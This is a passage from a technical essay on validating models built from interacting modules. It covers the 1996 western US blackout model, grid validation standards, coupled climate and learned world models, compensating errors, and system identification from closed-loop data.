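The remaining differences are small compared with the original one, in which the simulated grid recovered and the real one collapsed. At −6.35 percent, each simulated swing is about 1.5 times as large as the last, so the modified model still slightly understates the instability at the end. Kosterev and his co-authors concluded that it met all four criteria, but they had set no numerical tolerance for any of them and were comparing the model with the same event they had used to repair it. Only the first comparison,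 which the standard database failed, was therefore a genuine test. The second shows that the revised model can reproduce this blackout, possibly with some errors cancelling others, but not that it would have predicted a different one.

Only some of the errors were interaction errors. The simplified model of the direct-current line was adequate while the surrounding voltages were normal, but failed when the rest of the grid pushed the line to its limits. The automatic control of the dams matters because extra power from one place affects lines elsewhere, and someone testing a single dam would have no reason to look for that effect. But the steam turbine models were wrong about the turbines themselves, and a test at each plant could have shown it.

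WSCC later required such tests for all generators larger than 10 megawatts, according to *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a white paper from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Engineers who visited the plants found models of the wrong type of equipment and models of stabilisers that were out of service. The end-to-end check had exposed a problem spread over hundreds of modules, but people had to find most of the individual faults by inspecting the plants.

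The utilities used the same model to decide how much power the lines could safely carry, so after the failed check they immediately cut the limit on the link to California from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts and the limit on the direct-current line from 3,100 to 2,000. They could restore the old limits only after a successful validation study. According to NERC, engineers needed nearly a year to reconstruct the conditions before the blackout and another six months to get the model to match what happened next.

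The available measurements also limited the check. Trudnowski (2026) points out in *Thirty Years after 1996* that the region had no synchronised wide-area monitoring at the time, so nobody could establish in detail which parts of the grid were swinging against which. Engineers knew of two north-south patterns of oscillation and mostly believed that the slower one was more troublesome. Later measurements showed that the faster one was more troublesome, and revealed a previously unknown east-west pattern. Bonneville now regularly makes small, controlled disturbances to the grid to measure how these oscillations die away.

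### What happened to the load model

In August 2000 the western grid had another poorly damped oscillation, and engineers adjusted the share of load modeled as motors until the model fitted both that event and the 1996 blackout. From early 2002, the region's planning and operating studies treated 20 percent of all load as motors, in every season and location. Engineers called this model "interim" and meant it for one urgent problem, the oscillations on the link to California.

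The interim model failed to reproduce a different event, the slow recovery of voltage after a short circuit in a hot city. Recovery sometimes takes many seconds because the compressors in home air conditioners stall and draw heavy current until they switch off. Utilities in California, Florida and the south-east had seen this since the 1980s, but in simulations with the interim model the voltage recovered at once. The model used the three-phase motors found in industry, whereas home air conditioners have single-phase motors, and it left out the local wires between the substation and the house. Neither flaw had prevented it from fitting the two oscillations.

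Its successor is far more detailed. In *Development and Implementation of Composite Load Model in WECC*, Kosterev, Wen and colleagues (2015) describe a model that combines four kinds of motor with electronic loads, other loads and a simplified local network. (WECC is the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which replaced WSCC.) The model has more than 120 parameters, and its mix of loads varies by season, hour and type of substation, and across twelve climate zones. Engineers at Bonneville found that it reproduced the damping of the oscillation in 2000 better than the conventional model did, and Southern California Edison used it to match several cases of slow voltage recovery.

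All of WECC's standard planning and operating cases have included the composite model since 2014, but they first used a version that assumed air conditioners never stall. Engineers could describe well what a stalled compressor does to the grid, but they could not yet predict how many compressors would stall in a given fault, and the model with stalling predicted worse outcomes than occurred in real events. New laboratory tests suggested one reason. Whether a compressor stalls depends on the exact point in the alternating-current cycle at which the fault begins, and on whether the voltage falls instantly or, as in practice, over a cycle. The developers decided to leave stalling out until they had validated that part of the model against more real events.

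A model can match observation on one output and miss on another, so the result of a check can depend on which outputs the tester examines. In June 2004, a long-lasting fault in the West caused three nuclear generators to disconnect. The simulation reproduced the system frequency and the flows on the main lines reasonably well, but it overstated the generators' output of reactive power, which supports the voltage, by nearly 50 percent.

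### Rules for testing parts and wholes

In its 2010 paper, NERC observed that utilities regularly validated individual components but did not usually test the model of the whole interconnected grid. It recommended doing both routinely. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, had already issued an order, quoted in NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), requiring "that the models be validated against actual system responses" and modified if they were not accurate enough.

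North American rules now treat components and the whole system separately. For components, NERC's *MOD-026-2* (2025) requires owners to supply models of the equipment they have in service and evidence that they have verified those models. The standard became enforceable on 1 April 2026, according to the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova. For the system, NERC's *MOD-033-1* (2014) requires each planning coordinator, an organisation responsible for planning one part of the grid, to compare its model with the real system's behaviour, both in steady conditions and in response to a disturbance. If no suitable disturbance occurs within 24 months, the coordinator must use the next one that does. NERC has since proposed a revision because a growing number of solar, wind and battery plants connect through power electronics. The Federal Register (2026) recorded NERC's request for FERC's approval in February.

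The system-level rule is weaker than the procedure at the start of this section in two respects. Each coordinator decides which differences are unacceptable, so there is no common tolerance. Under the proposed revision, NERC's *MOD-033-3* (2025), a coordinator also still tests only the model of its own portion of the grid, using a local event. Passing these regional checks would be little evidence of how well the regions' models work together in a disturbance as large as the 1996 swings, which ran from Canada to California.

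NERC did not impose a tolerance because, as it argued in the 2010 paper, validity is a matter of engineering judgement rather than a rigid pass or fail. A model that showed growing oscillations in 1996 would have been useful even if its curves did not match exactly, and a model tuned to match one set of curves perfectly may fail when conditions change. That is sensible advice for engineers who interpret the results themselves and keep a safety margin. But a safety guarantee of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs a numerical tolerance, because ε has no meaning until someone decides how large an error makes the model wrong.

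### Two composed models built with machine learning

Developers of learned world models run whole-model tests too, but often against something other than the physical world. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, built world models of two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, out of hundreds of short programs written by a language model. Each program covers one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. The system combines them by multiplying their predictions:

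p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to a possible next observation, and the weight θᵢ sets how much that program counts. A program that makes no prediction about a feature gives every value of that feature the same probability, so it doesn't change the result. The system fits all the weights together on recorded play and discards programs whose weight is close to zero. It learned from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames per game, followed by a limited amount of its own play.

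The researchers tested the joined model with one-step predictions on 1,000 frames of random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted 76 percent of the moving objects' attributes correctly, but only 31 percent of complete observations. We should expect such a gap when many parts have to be right at once. If four attributes were each right 76 percent of the time, independently, all four would be right only about a third of the time. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes a single program for the whole game, predicted 10 percent of complete observations correctly.

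A prediction check can reveal little if the recorded inputs rarely involve the mechanics it is meant to test. In Pong, for example, all the methods scored about the same because a random player rarely hits the ball, so the test frames contained little of the game's mechanics. The model of Montezuma's Revenge also had a problem with how its predictions combined. The system predicts each attribute separately, so individually plausible values can combine into an impossible scene. The researchers added rules to exclude such scenes. One-step accuracy barely changed, but a planner succeeded in five of nine attempts instead of two.

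In these tests the modelled world is itself a computer program, so comparing the predictions with the game tests them directly against the target. The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers adapted software to read the objects' positions reliably, and they could generate as many test frames as they wanted, which nobody can do for a power grid in a crisis.

*SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) joins two neural networks that separate teams developed, one for the atmosphere and one for the ocean. The atmosphere module advances in six-hour steps. After 20 steps, the software averages the heat, water and wind stress that reached the sea over those five days and passes the averages to the ocean module. The ocean module then takes one five-day step and returns the new sea-surface temperature and sea ice. Together, the modules have nearly 600 million parameters.

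SamudrACE imitates another simulator, CM4, a physics-based climate model from an American government laboratory. Its data came from a 200-year CM4 run with pre-industrial greenhouse gases and aerosols. The developers trained on the first 155 years, used the next five to choose between versions, and kept the last 40 for testing. Close agreement would show that SamudrACE is a good copy of CM4, but the copy would include any errors CM4 makes about the real climate. The developers do not expect SamudrACE to cope with rising carbon dioxide, which was absent from its training data. Other groups have trained on the observed climate instead. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), a paper on a related climate emulator, gives DLESyM as an example of a model that joins a learned atmosphere and ocean in this way.

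The study is still informative as a test of composition. The developers first trained each module with inputs from CM4, and each reproduced CM4's climate well under those conditions. When they connected the two, the global root-mean-square error in average surface temperatures was 2.265 degrees, larger than for either module alone. They then trained the ocean module further while it was connected to the atmosphere module, and the error fell to 0.355 degrees. In a second round of training, they adjusted both modules.

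The joined training covered only 20 simulated days at a time, but the test was a free run of 40 years, or about 58,000 atmosphere steps. The model stayed stable, with average errors similar to those of the separate modules. It also produced El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, which neither module can generate alone because it depends on the ocean and atmosphere acting on each other. But in the model's strongest La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, the monitored part of the Pacific cooled by only 1.6 degrees, compared with 2.4 in CM4. Fluctuations that take longer than four years were also too weak, and the model slightly underestimated extreme rainfall.

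Duncan and colleagues also found why the first connection had gone so badly. CM4's ocean data were five-day averages, which best describe the middle of each period. When training the modules separately, the developers had matched each average to the end of its period, so the timing of a given sea temperature differed by two and a half days between the two modules. In an earlier version, the modules had been trained on slightly different records of coastal sea ice, which caused large temperature errors along icy coasts. Both inconsistencies became visible only once the modules ran on each other's outputs instead of recorded inputs.

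Correcting the timing removed the large errors in sea-surface temperature before any joint training, but the developers published their main results with the misaligned version. After joint training, the corrected version had a slightly lower average error across all variables than the misaligned one, but it was a little worse on the patterns of surface temperature and rainfall and produced a weaker El Niño cycle. The developers consider the corrected timing the right choice for future versions.

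## What does a whole-model result say about the individual modules?

After joint training, SamudrACE reproduced its target climate well even though its two modules still differed by two and a half days in the timing of sea temperatures. A good whole-model result therefore doesn't show that the modules are right. Yet developers have to decide whether to repair a module, replace it with a newer version or reuse it in the next island's model.

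### Errors that cancel

Compensating errors are errors in different modules that cancel in the outputs the tester compares with observation. In an example with new numbers, the utility wants to predict how far the frequency falls when ten thousand islanders switch on their kettles at half-time. Each real kettle draws 2 kilowatts, so demand rises by 20 megawatts. The real frequency falls by 0.3 hertz for every 10 megawatts, so it falls by 0.6 hertz in total. The model's demand module assumes 3-kilowatt kettles, and therefore a rise of 30 megawatts, but its grid module assumes a fall of only 0.2 hertz for every 10 megawatts. The two errors cancel, so the model also predicts a fall of 0.6 hertz and passes the test.

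In units of ten thousand kettles, 10 megawatts and 0.1 hertz, the true gains are 2 for the first module and 3 for the second, while the modelled gains are 3 and 2. An input of u produces 6u in both cases, so repeating the test with more or fewer kettles would not expose the errors. These checks constrain only the product of the gains, so a model with gains of 1.5 and 4 would also pass.

The errors show up when something acts on the interface between the modules. If a generator failure at half-time removes 10 megawatts, the shortage grows by 1 unit. The real frequency falls by (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 units, but the model predicts a fall of only (3 + 1) × 2 = 8. With a loss of 16 megawatts, the real frequency drops to 48.92 hertz and the model predicts 49.08, so a verifier relying on the model would wrongly conclude that the frequency stays above 49 hertz. An AI controller also acts on this interface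 whenever it changes the plant's output or discharges the battery. If it does so in ways the old controller never did, it can expose errors that don't appear in years of records.

Compensating errors also make repairs look like mistakes. If the utility measures some kettles and corrects only the demand module's gain, to 2, the model predicts a fall of 0.4 hertz instead of 0.6. If it corrects only the grid module, the model predicts a fall of 0.9 hertz. A developer who accepts only changes that improve the end-to-end check would reject either correction.

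How strongly a pass supports the modules depends on where their gains came from. If two teams measured the gains separately and neither had seen the frequency record, a model with large errors in both gains would pass only if the errors happened to cancel, which is possible but unlikely. If the developers instead adjusted one gain until the model matched that single record, the match was guaranteed and is no evidence for either module.

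### Tuning in coupled climate models

The best-documented examples come from climate science, where research groups have joined atmosphere, ocean, land and ice modules for decades. Clouds and turbulence are too small for these models to calculate directly, so developers represent their overall effect with simplified sub-models called parameterisations. Some settings in these sub-models are uncertain, so developers tune them, which means adjusting them until the climate model fits chosen observations better, much as engineers adjusted the share of motors in the grid model after the 1996 blackout.

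Early coupled models had energy budgets so far out of balance that they quickly drifted away from the observed climate, according to a 2012 paper by Mauritsen and colleagues quoted in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part four* (2014). Modellers countered the drift with flux corrections, which add or remove heat and fresh water as the model runs. Flux corrections fell out of favour once models had improved enough to do without them.

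A variant of the kettle example shows how tuning and flux correction differ. This time both modules have a gain of 3, which is right for the grid module but wrong for the demand module. Together they predict a fall of 0.9 hertz for ten thousand kettles, but the record shows 0.6. Developers who tune the model might lower the grid module's gain to 2, which makes both modules wrong. Developers who use a flux correction leave the grid module alone and subtract 10 megawatts at the interface.

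| Event | Real fall in frequency | Tuned model | Flux-corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kettles | 0.6 Hz | 0.6 Hz | 0.6 Hz |
| 10,000 kettles and a loss of 10 megawatts | 0.9 Hz | 0.8 Hz | 0.9 Hz |
| 20,000 kettles | 1.2 Hz | 1.2 Hz | 1.5 Hz |

The tuned model makes a wrong prediction for the generator failure. The flux-corrected model makes a wrong prediction for the larger number of kettles, because its correction is the right size only for ten thousand kettles. But the correction is a single visible number, so anyone who reads the model can see how large the unexplained error is, whereas in the tuned model the same error is hidden in what looks like a fact about the grid.

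Dommenget and Rezny (2018), in *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models*, compared the two methods in the Globally Resolved Energy Balance (GREB) model, a simple model of the world's climate. They ran ensembles of "perturbed physics" experiments, in which the same model is run many times with altered physical settings. Their released data, *GREB Tuning experiments* (ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate System Science, 2017), cover 1979 to 1999 and 2070 to 2099.

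Dommenget and Rezny found that tuning could improve the fit with the past climate, but did not bring the model closer to the "true" physics or significantly improve projections of future change. On average, tuning had limited skill because the system is complex and modellers have limited computing time and observations for choosing the settings. It also introduced artificial compensating errors between sub-models, which they expect to hamper further development. Flux correction performed well in most respects and did not create such errors. It was also simpler, more transparent and needed fewer resources. Because GREB is a simple model, they describe the work as a pilot study and call for similar experiments with full-scale models.

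Researchers have found compensating errors in full-scale models too. El Niño grows through the Bjerknes feedback, in which warmer water in the eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, and the weaker winds let the water warm further. Thermal damping limits this growth, because warmer water loses more heat to the air. Yu, Dommenget and colleagues (2026) point out in *A systematic atmospheric parameter optimization method to improve ENSO simulation* that some models may produce an El Niño of the right size only because the Bjerknes feedback and the thermal damping are both too weak. These models would pass an end-to-end check on the size of El Niño.

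Yu and colleagues tried to improve the feedbacks directly in ICON XPP, a German climate model. They varied 21 settings of the atmosphere module, trying ten values for each, in runs without an interactive ocean. The best combination reduced a combined score of El Niño errors by 30 percent. They then tuned the six most influential settings in the coupled model, but its simulation of El Niño improved only moderately. The simulated planet also became unrealistically warm, and they had to adjust settings that control turbulence to cool it. Atmosphere-only runs are poorly suited to revealing such a problem, because modellers prescribe the sea temperatures instead of letting them respond.

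### Which effects survive coupling?

The Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in Paris has made a more systematic comparison. Calibrating one version of its model took three years of improvements, bug fixes and manual tuning, and its researchers would like to do more of this work in atmosphere-only runs, which need less computing. *Linking Atmosphere‐Only and Coupled Climate Simulations Through Perturbed Parameter Ensembles*, a draft paper by Ferster, Mignot and colleagues, therefore compares two ensembles of 120 simulations each. The atmosphere-only runs lasted two years and used average observed sea temperatures and sea ice in place of the ocean module. In the coupled runs, the atmosphere and ocean modules interacted for at least 20 years. Each atmosphere-only run was paired with a coupled run that had the same values for twelve settings, although the four ocean and sea-ice settings affected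 only the coupled runs.

One result from the atmosphere-only model carried over almost directly to the coupled model. Depending on its settings, the atmosphere-only model absorbed between 0 and 5 watts per square metre more than it emitted. Sea temperature in the matching coupled run rose almost linearly with this surplus. A two-year run of one module could therefore predict an important property of the coupled model.

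Ferster and colleagues compared air temperatures at different heights and latitudes in the atmosphere-only and coupled ensembles. They extracted the main pattern of differences between runs in each ensemble, and the correlation between the two patterns was only 0.36. The coupled pattern depended almost entirely on how warm the sea had become, and when they removed the effect of sea temperature statistically, the correlation rose to 0.87. In the atmosphere-only runs, two settings that control high clouds had the strongest influence on the main pattern, one of them the speed at which ice crystals fall. In the coupled runs, a setting for low clouds and one for mixing in the upper ocean had more influence. High clouds still had an effect in the coupled runs, but the sea's much larger response masked it.

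This model's developers also knowingly compensate for an error in one module. The atmosphere module doesn't conserve energy exactly and loses roughly 0.7 to 1 watt per square metre. Partly to allow for this, the developers tune it to a surplus of 2.7 watts when it runs alone, a value they chose because it gave a steady climate in the coupled model. In the new ensembles, the surplus that best matched observed sea temperatures was slightly higher, at 3.1 to 3.4 watts. The target depends on how the coupled model behaves, so a team reusing this atmosphere module with a different ocean module would probably have to find a new target.

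Some module-level results are more robust when modules are coupled. *On the Correspondence between Atmosphere-Only and Coupled Simulations* compares the two kinds of run for models in CMIP6, the sixth round of an international model comparison. The cloud responses that amplify or reduce warming corresponded closely between the two at nearly every location, even for individual properties such as cloud amount and altitude. Developers can therefore use paired runs to learn which effects carry over. But this agreement does not show that the simulated clouds are realistic, because both runs use the same cloud sub-models and may share their errors.

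### Can developers trace a failure to one module?

When a whole-model test fails, developers cannot deduce from the failure alone which module to repair. If the predicted frequency differs from the measured one, the error could be in the plant, demand or grid module, the recorded inputs, the frequency meter's reading, or more than one of these. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

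In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that climate models have a particularly severe form of the problem. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, reconstructs their argument, which has four premises about how these models work and how people build them:

1. Modules interact throughout a run. The outcome arises from this interaction, so nobody can obtain it by running the modules separately and combining their results.
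2. Developers build and test a new sub-model inside the model as it stands at the time. Its settings therefore reflect whatever the existing parts do, including their errors.
3. Developers also add "kludges", inelegant patches that improve the whole model's performance by the measures then in use. A kludge may not be a good choice for any other purpose.
4. Later parts come to depend on earlier parts, including the kludges, which limits what developers can change afterwards. Lenhard and Winsberg borrow the term "generative entrenchment" for this.

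They conclude that modellers cannot have "analytic understanding", which they define as the ability to tell how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. As evidence they cite the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989 and compared models from 31 groups. Its organisers had hoped to attribute errors to particular sub-models, but according to a review in the late 1990s, some errors remained unexplained. Later comparison projects postponed this goal or largely dropped it.

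In 2018 Lenhard extended the argument to tuning, which he said erodes modularity. In the tuned kettle model, for example, developers lowered the grid module's gain to compensate for a faulty demand module. The gain no longer describes the grid, so the grid module will give wrong results in any model where the demand module is sound.

O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists regularly diagnose errors, and that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that some errors in the comparison projects were tracked down. He also objects that their premises concern the complexity of a single model, while their examples come from comparisons of dozens of models that differ in many ways at once. Nobody on such a project knows how every model was built and tuned, and this alone could explain why diagnosis was difficult. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which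 says that modellers who want to understand cause and effect should make only one change at a time. Organisers comparing 31 finished models cannot follow this rule the way a developer working on one model can.

After a group at the American National Center for Atmospheric Research gave its climate model new emissions data, the model produced surface temperatures that were too high. The scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced most of the change to the sub-models for cloud formation, which respond to the small particles in the emissions data.

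### How Gleckler and colleagues found a cloud error

O'Loughlin's most instructive case comes from AMIP. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 atmosphere models that had all run with observed sea temperatures instead of an ocean module. They wanted to know what would happen if someone added one, so they used the energy that each model exchanged with the sea surface to calculate how much heat the ocean would have to carry from the tropics towards the poles. If the sea at some latitude keeps receiving more heat than it gives off but doesn't warm, currents must be carrying the excess elsewhere.

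Some models were clearly wrong: over much of the Southern Hemisphere, their implied ocean currents carried heat northwards, away from the South Pole. Earlier work had shown that models simulated clouds differently, so Gleckler and his co-authors calculated the clouds' effect on radiation, which is the planet's net radiation with clouds minus its net radiation without them. The models' values for this effect differed from observations and from one another. The strength of the effect also correlated with the energy reaching the sea surface, as expected from the energy budget equations.

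They then repeated the heat transport calculation, using observations to correct the clouds' effect on radiation and keeping the rest of the models' data. The implied transport in the Southern Hemisphere no longer ran in the wrong direction. This informal test identified which part of the models to work on, though not what was wrong with the clouds in each of the 15 models. The researchers also found an interaction error before anyone had joined the modules, because they had checked a quantity that an ocean module would later receive.

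The case counts against the claim that nobody can ever locate an error, but Lenhard and Winsberg could still answer that it doesn't reveal how much of the error is due to clouds. O'Loughlin thinks this answer would dismiss any diagnosis without a look at the evidence. But Lenhard and Winsberg have a point about exact shares, as the feedback loop between the island's solar panels and its grid frequency shows. If both true gains are 0.95, overstating each by 5 percent raises the predicted shortage from about 10 megawatts to about 200. Correcting either gain alone lowers the prediction to about 19 megawatts, and then correcting the other lowers it to about 10. Whichever module the utility corrects first therefore seems responsible for about 95 percent of the error. There is no correct way to divide the error between the modules, but the utility can still discover that both gains are too high.

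### Measuring, replacing and swapping

The Duhem-Quine problem is hardest for a tester who sees only the final output, and measuring at an interface between modules gives the tester more information. If the model predicted 30 megawatts of extra demand at half-time and the measured value is 20, that single reading exposes the kettle error, which no number of frequency readings could do. In a chain of modules, a tester can measure at the middle, find which half contains the fault, and repeat the process within that half. If exactly one of sixteen modules is faulty, four measurements are enough to find it.

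Faults are harder to locate in a loop, because every value in it depends on every module. If demand is higher than predicted, the demand module may be wrong, or it may be responding correctly to a wrong frequency from the grid module. To tell which, the tester can replace the grid module with the recorded frequency. If the predicted demand is still wrong, the fault lies in the demand module or its other inputs. This replacement would invalidate an end-to-end check, but it helps explain why one failed. AMIP likewise used observed sea temperatures in place of an ocean model.

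The method can miss errors that matter only because the loop amplifies them, such as the 5 percent errors in the solar panels' response and the grid module. If each module looks acceptable on recorded inputs but the joined model fails, the tester should calculate the loop gain before passing any module.

Swapping means running the joined model with an alternative version of one module. If the error disappears, the original module was probably at fault, unless the new one contains an error that cancels another. Swapping one module at a time can also mislead when two errors in the original model cancel each other. In the original kettle model, replacing just the demand module or just the grid module with a correct one makes the prediction worse, and only replacing both brings it back to 0.6 hertz. Testers who have two versions of each module should try all four combinations and also compare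 the values at the interface.

Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque, in an unfinished draft from the same research community in Paris, combine replacement with swapping. They study two parts of an atmosphere model, one that produces clouds and one that calculates how much sunlight the clouds reflect. The second part can use either Spartacus, which accounts for light passing through the sides of clouds, or Tripleclouds, which ignores this effect but takes less computation. Ignoring it makes small cumulus clouds about 10 watts per square metre too bright when the sun is high, and too dim by about the same amount when the sun is low.

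They first replaced the cloud sub-model with clouds from a detailed simulation with 25-metre resolution, so that any remaining error had to come from the calculation of sunlight. Then they put the cloud sub-model back and tuned it until the reflected sunlight was right with the sun at several heights. When they calculated the sunlight with Tripleclouds, they could match it only if they made the sub-model produce too much cloud, which made up for the missing brightness when the sun was low.

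When the researchers tuned the model to reflected sunlight averaged over the sun's positions, and gave Tripleclouds more suitable settings, the model reproduced both the clouds and the sunlight reasonably well. Adding outputs to a test can thus make a module worse if developers tune it to outputs that another module cannot get right. The experiment covers only a few idealised cloud scenes, and its reference values come from detailed simulations instead of observations. But the researchers could see the compensation because they knew what the clouds should look like, whereas satellite measurements of reflected sunlight alone would not have revealed it.

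Tuning can help with diagnosis when researchers explore many settings instead of looking for the best one. Fuglestvedt, Fjeldså and colleagues (2026) did this for the Norwegian climate model NorESM3 in *A perturbed parameter ensemble for the coupled Earth system model NorESM3*. They varied settings in the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice modules together and compared the runs with observations, to help distinguish errors that respond to tuning from errors that probably come from the model's structure. An error that persists under every plausible combination of settings suggests a missing process or a wrong equation. If some combination removes the error, its cause remains ambiguous, because the new settings may be correct or may merely compensate for another error.

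### Keeping one module's error out of another's estimates

Developers can also limit the damage when they estimate settings statistically. In Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown settings and updates it with data. Let θ be the demand module's gain and φ the grid module's gain. Data z, from meters on a sample of kettles, concern θ alone. Data y, the recorded fall in frequency, depend on both gains. The usual joint analysis uses everything at once:

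p(θ, φ | z, y) ∝ p(θ) · p(φ) · p(z | θ) · p(y | θ, φ)

If both modules have the right form, this makes full use of the data. But if the grid module is wrong, the frequency record can distort the estimate of kettle power. Say the meters give 2.0 kilowatts per kettle with a standard error of 0.2. The recorded fall is 6 units with a standard error of 0.2, and the developers have fixed the grid module's gain at 2, although it should be 3. Under that assumption, a fall of 6 units means that kettles draw 3.0 kilowatts, with a standard error of 0.1. If there is no other prior information, the joint analysis weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error and arrives at

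(25 × 2.0 + 100 × 3.0) / 125 = 2.8 kilowatts

with a standard error of 0.09. The estimate is far from the true value of 2 and looks more certain than the meter readings did.

Modular inference, also called "cut" inference, blocks this influence. The analyst estimates the demand module's gain from the meter data alone and then estimates the grid module's gain given that result:

p_cut(θ, φ) = p(θ | z) · p(φ | θ, y)

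Information flows from the demand module to the grid module but not back, so the estimate for kettles stays at 2.0 kilowatts. If the grid module's gain is still fixed at 2, the model now predicts a fall of 4 units where the record shows 6, and the developers can see from the mismatch that something is wrong. If they let the gain vary, they correctly estimate it at about 3.

The cut discards useful information when the grid module is right. With the correct grid gain of 3, using the frequency record would have reduced the standard error for kettle power from 0.2 to about 0.06 kilowatts. Some statisticians therefore use intermediate versions, which let the shared data influence the protected module with reduced weight. In the faulty example, giving the frequency record a tenth of its normal weight would move the estimate from 2.0 to about 2.3 kilowatts instead of 2.8.

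The analyst also has to decide beforehand which module to protect, and a cut is only as reliable as the separate evidence for that module. If the meters were faulty and showed 3 kilowatts, the cut would preserve that error, and the analyst would then estimate a grid gain of 2, reproducing the original pair of compensating errors.

The IPSL group follows a related strategy when it tunes its climate model in stages. To choose settings for their 120 pairs of runs, Ferster and colleagues first tested a single column of the atmosphere against detailed simulations of low clouds, which ruled out 71.7 percent of the combinations of settings. They then ran the whole atmosphere module and compared its radiation and rainfall with observations, which raised the share ruled out to 98.8 percent. Data from later stages can influence the cloud settings in this procedure, unlike in a strict cut, but only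 within the range the cloud tests left open.

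## Can system identification recover how the modules interact?

More than one combination of settings may fit the record equally well. System identification, the estimation of a model's structure or parameters from recorded inputs and outputs, includes a theory of when this happens and which data would prevent it.

Suppose the utility wants to know how the island's frequency responds to the plant. It would proceed in five steps.

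1. Choose a family of models. Let x be the deviation of the frequency from 50 hertz, in tenths of a hertz, and u the plant's departure from its scheduled output, in some fixed unit. The utility assumes that the deviation one second later is x' = a·x + b·u. Here a describes what happens to a deviation if the plant does nothing, and b describes the plant's effect.
2. Excite the system, for example by raising and lowering the plant's output slightly in a pattern chosen beforehand.
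3. Record x and u every second.
4. Fit the model by finding the values of a and b that make the squared one-step errors as small as possible.
5. Test the fitted model on a record that played no part in the fitting. If the remaining errors rise and fall with some other variable, such as the price of electricity, the family lacks a term and the utility returns to the first step.

If a is 1.2 and b is 1, two noise-free readings are enough to recover both. With u = 0, a deviation of 1 becomes 1.2, which gives a. If the plant then cuts its output by one unit, the deviation becomes 0.44 instead of 1.44, so b is 1.

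A parameter or coupling is identifiable if the available data could determine a single value for it. This depends partly on which variables the utility records. In the kettle example, the two gains were not identifiable from the frequency alone, but they would be if the utility also measured demand.

Identifiability also depends on how the input varies. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies in enough independent ways. The exact definition uses a window of L consecutive values that slides along the input record. The input is persistently exciting of order L if no position in the window always holds the same weighted sum of the others. A constant input only reaches order 1, because the second value always equals the first. A sine wave reaches order 2, and random switching between two levels reaches any order if the record is long enough.

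Under Willems' fundamental lemma, if the input can influence all n state variables of a linear system, an input of order n + 1 produces sufficiently varied data. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) expresses the requirement for varied data as a rank condition, meaning that when the recorded inputs and states are written as rows of a table, no row may be a linear combination of the others. An engineer who has recorded all the states can check this directly. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) treats the lemma as a guide to choosing inputs, but describes the design of experiments with noisy data as largely unexplored.

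### Data recorded under a controller

Now suppose the utility has only records of normal operation, during which a controller always set u = −0.7·x. Substituting this into the model gives

x' = (a − 0.7·b)·x

In the records, every deviation halves each second, so a − 0.7·b = 0.5. Both a = 1.2, b = 1 and a = 0.85, b = 0.5 satisfy this equation. The rank condition fails because the input is always −0.7 times the state, which makes one row of the data table a multiple of the other. More records of this kind would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two models. Random disturbances don't help, because the controller responds to them in the same proportion.

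The two models nevertheless describe very different islands. With the controller off, a deviation grows to about 6.2 times its initial size over ten seconds in the first model and shrinks to about 0.2 times in the second. The table shows the factor by which a deviation changes per second under several controllers.

| Controller | a = 1.2, b = 1 | a = 0.85, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7·x (the recorded one) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
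| Off | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| u = −0.1·x | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| u = −2.3·x | −1.1 | −0.3 |

Suppose a verifier uses the second model to approve an AI controller that corrects deviations strongly, with u = −2.3·x. If the first model is the right one, the controller will make the grid unstable, because it multiplies each deviation by −1.1, producing a larger one in the opposite direction. Both models would have passed every end-to-end check on records of normal operation.

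The records do show that the old controller halves deviations, whichever model is right. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that engineers can solve some analysis and control problems with data too poor to identify the system, while other problems require data that identify it. A utility that keeps its old controller may never need to know a and b, but it does need them if it wants a proof about a new one.

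### Ways to separate the parameters

The most direct remedy is to add a probing signal d to the controller's orders, so that u = −0.7·x + d. The next deviation is then 0.5·x + b·d. With x = 2 and d = 1, that deviation is 2 if b = 1 and 1.5 if b = 0.5. Bonneville probes the western American grid this way, with small, controlled disturbances.

Small probes are safer but take longer. If random disturbances have a standard deviation σ_w and the probe has a standard deviation σ_d, the standard error of b after N seconds is about

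σ_w / (σ_d·√N)

The utility can estimate b to within 0.05 in 400 seconds if the probe is as large as the disturbances, but it needs 40,000 seconds, or about eleven hours, if the probe is a tenth as large. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) deals with choosing probes that keep the output within set limits. It proves, for a standard class of linear models, that a sufficiently rich probe always makes the system identifiable. It also proves that engineers need no probe if the controller is complex enough or has a long enough delay. For example, if the island's controller reacted to deviations one second late, u would no longer be a fixed multiple of x, and ordinary disturbances would separate a from b.

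Changing the controller's setting can also distinguish the two models. If the utility ran it for a while with u = −0.3·x, deviations would shrink by a factor of 0.9 in the first model and 0.7 in the second.

A separate test of one module can also supply the missing information. If the manufacturer has measured the plant's effect and found that b is 1, the records of normal operation imply that a is 1.2. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which two parameters are identifiable without a controller but not with one. It concludes more generally that identifiability under a controller depends on what engineers already know about the system and the controller, and on which inputs they can vary.

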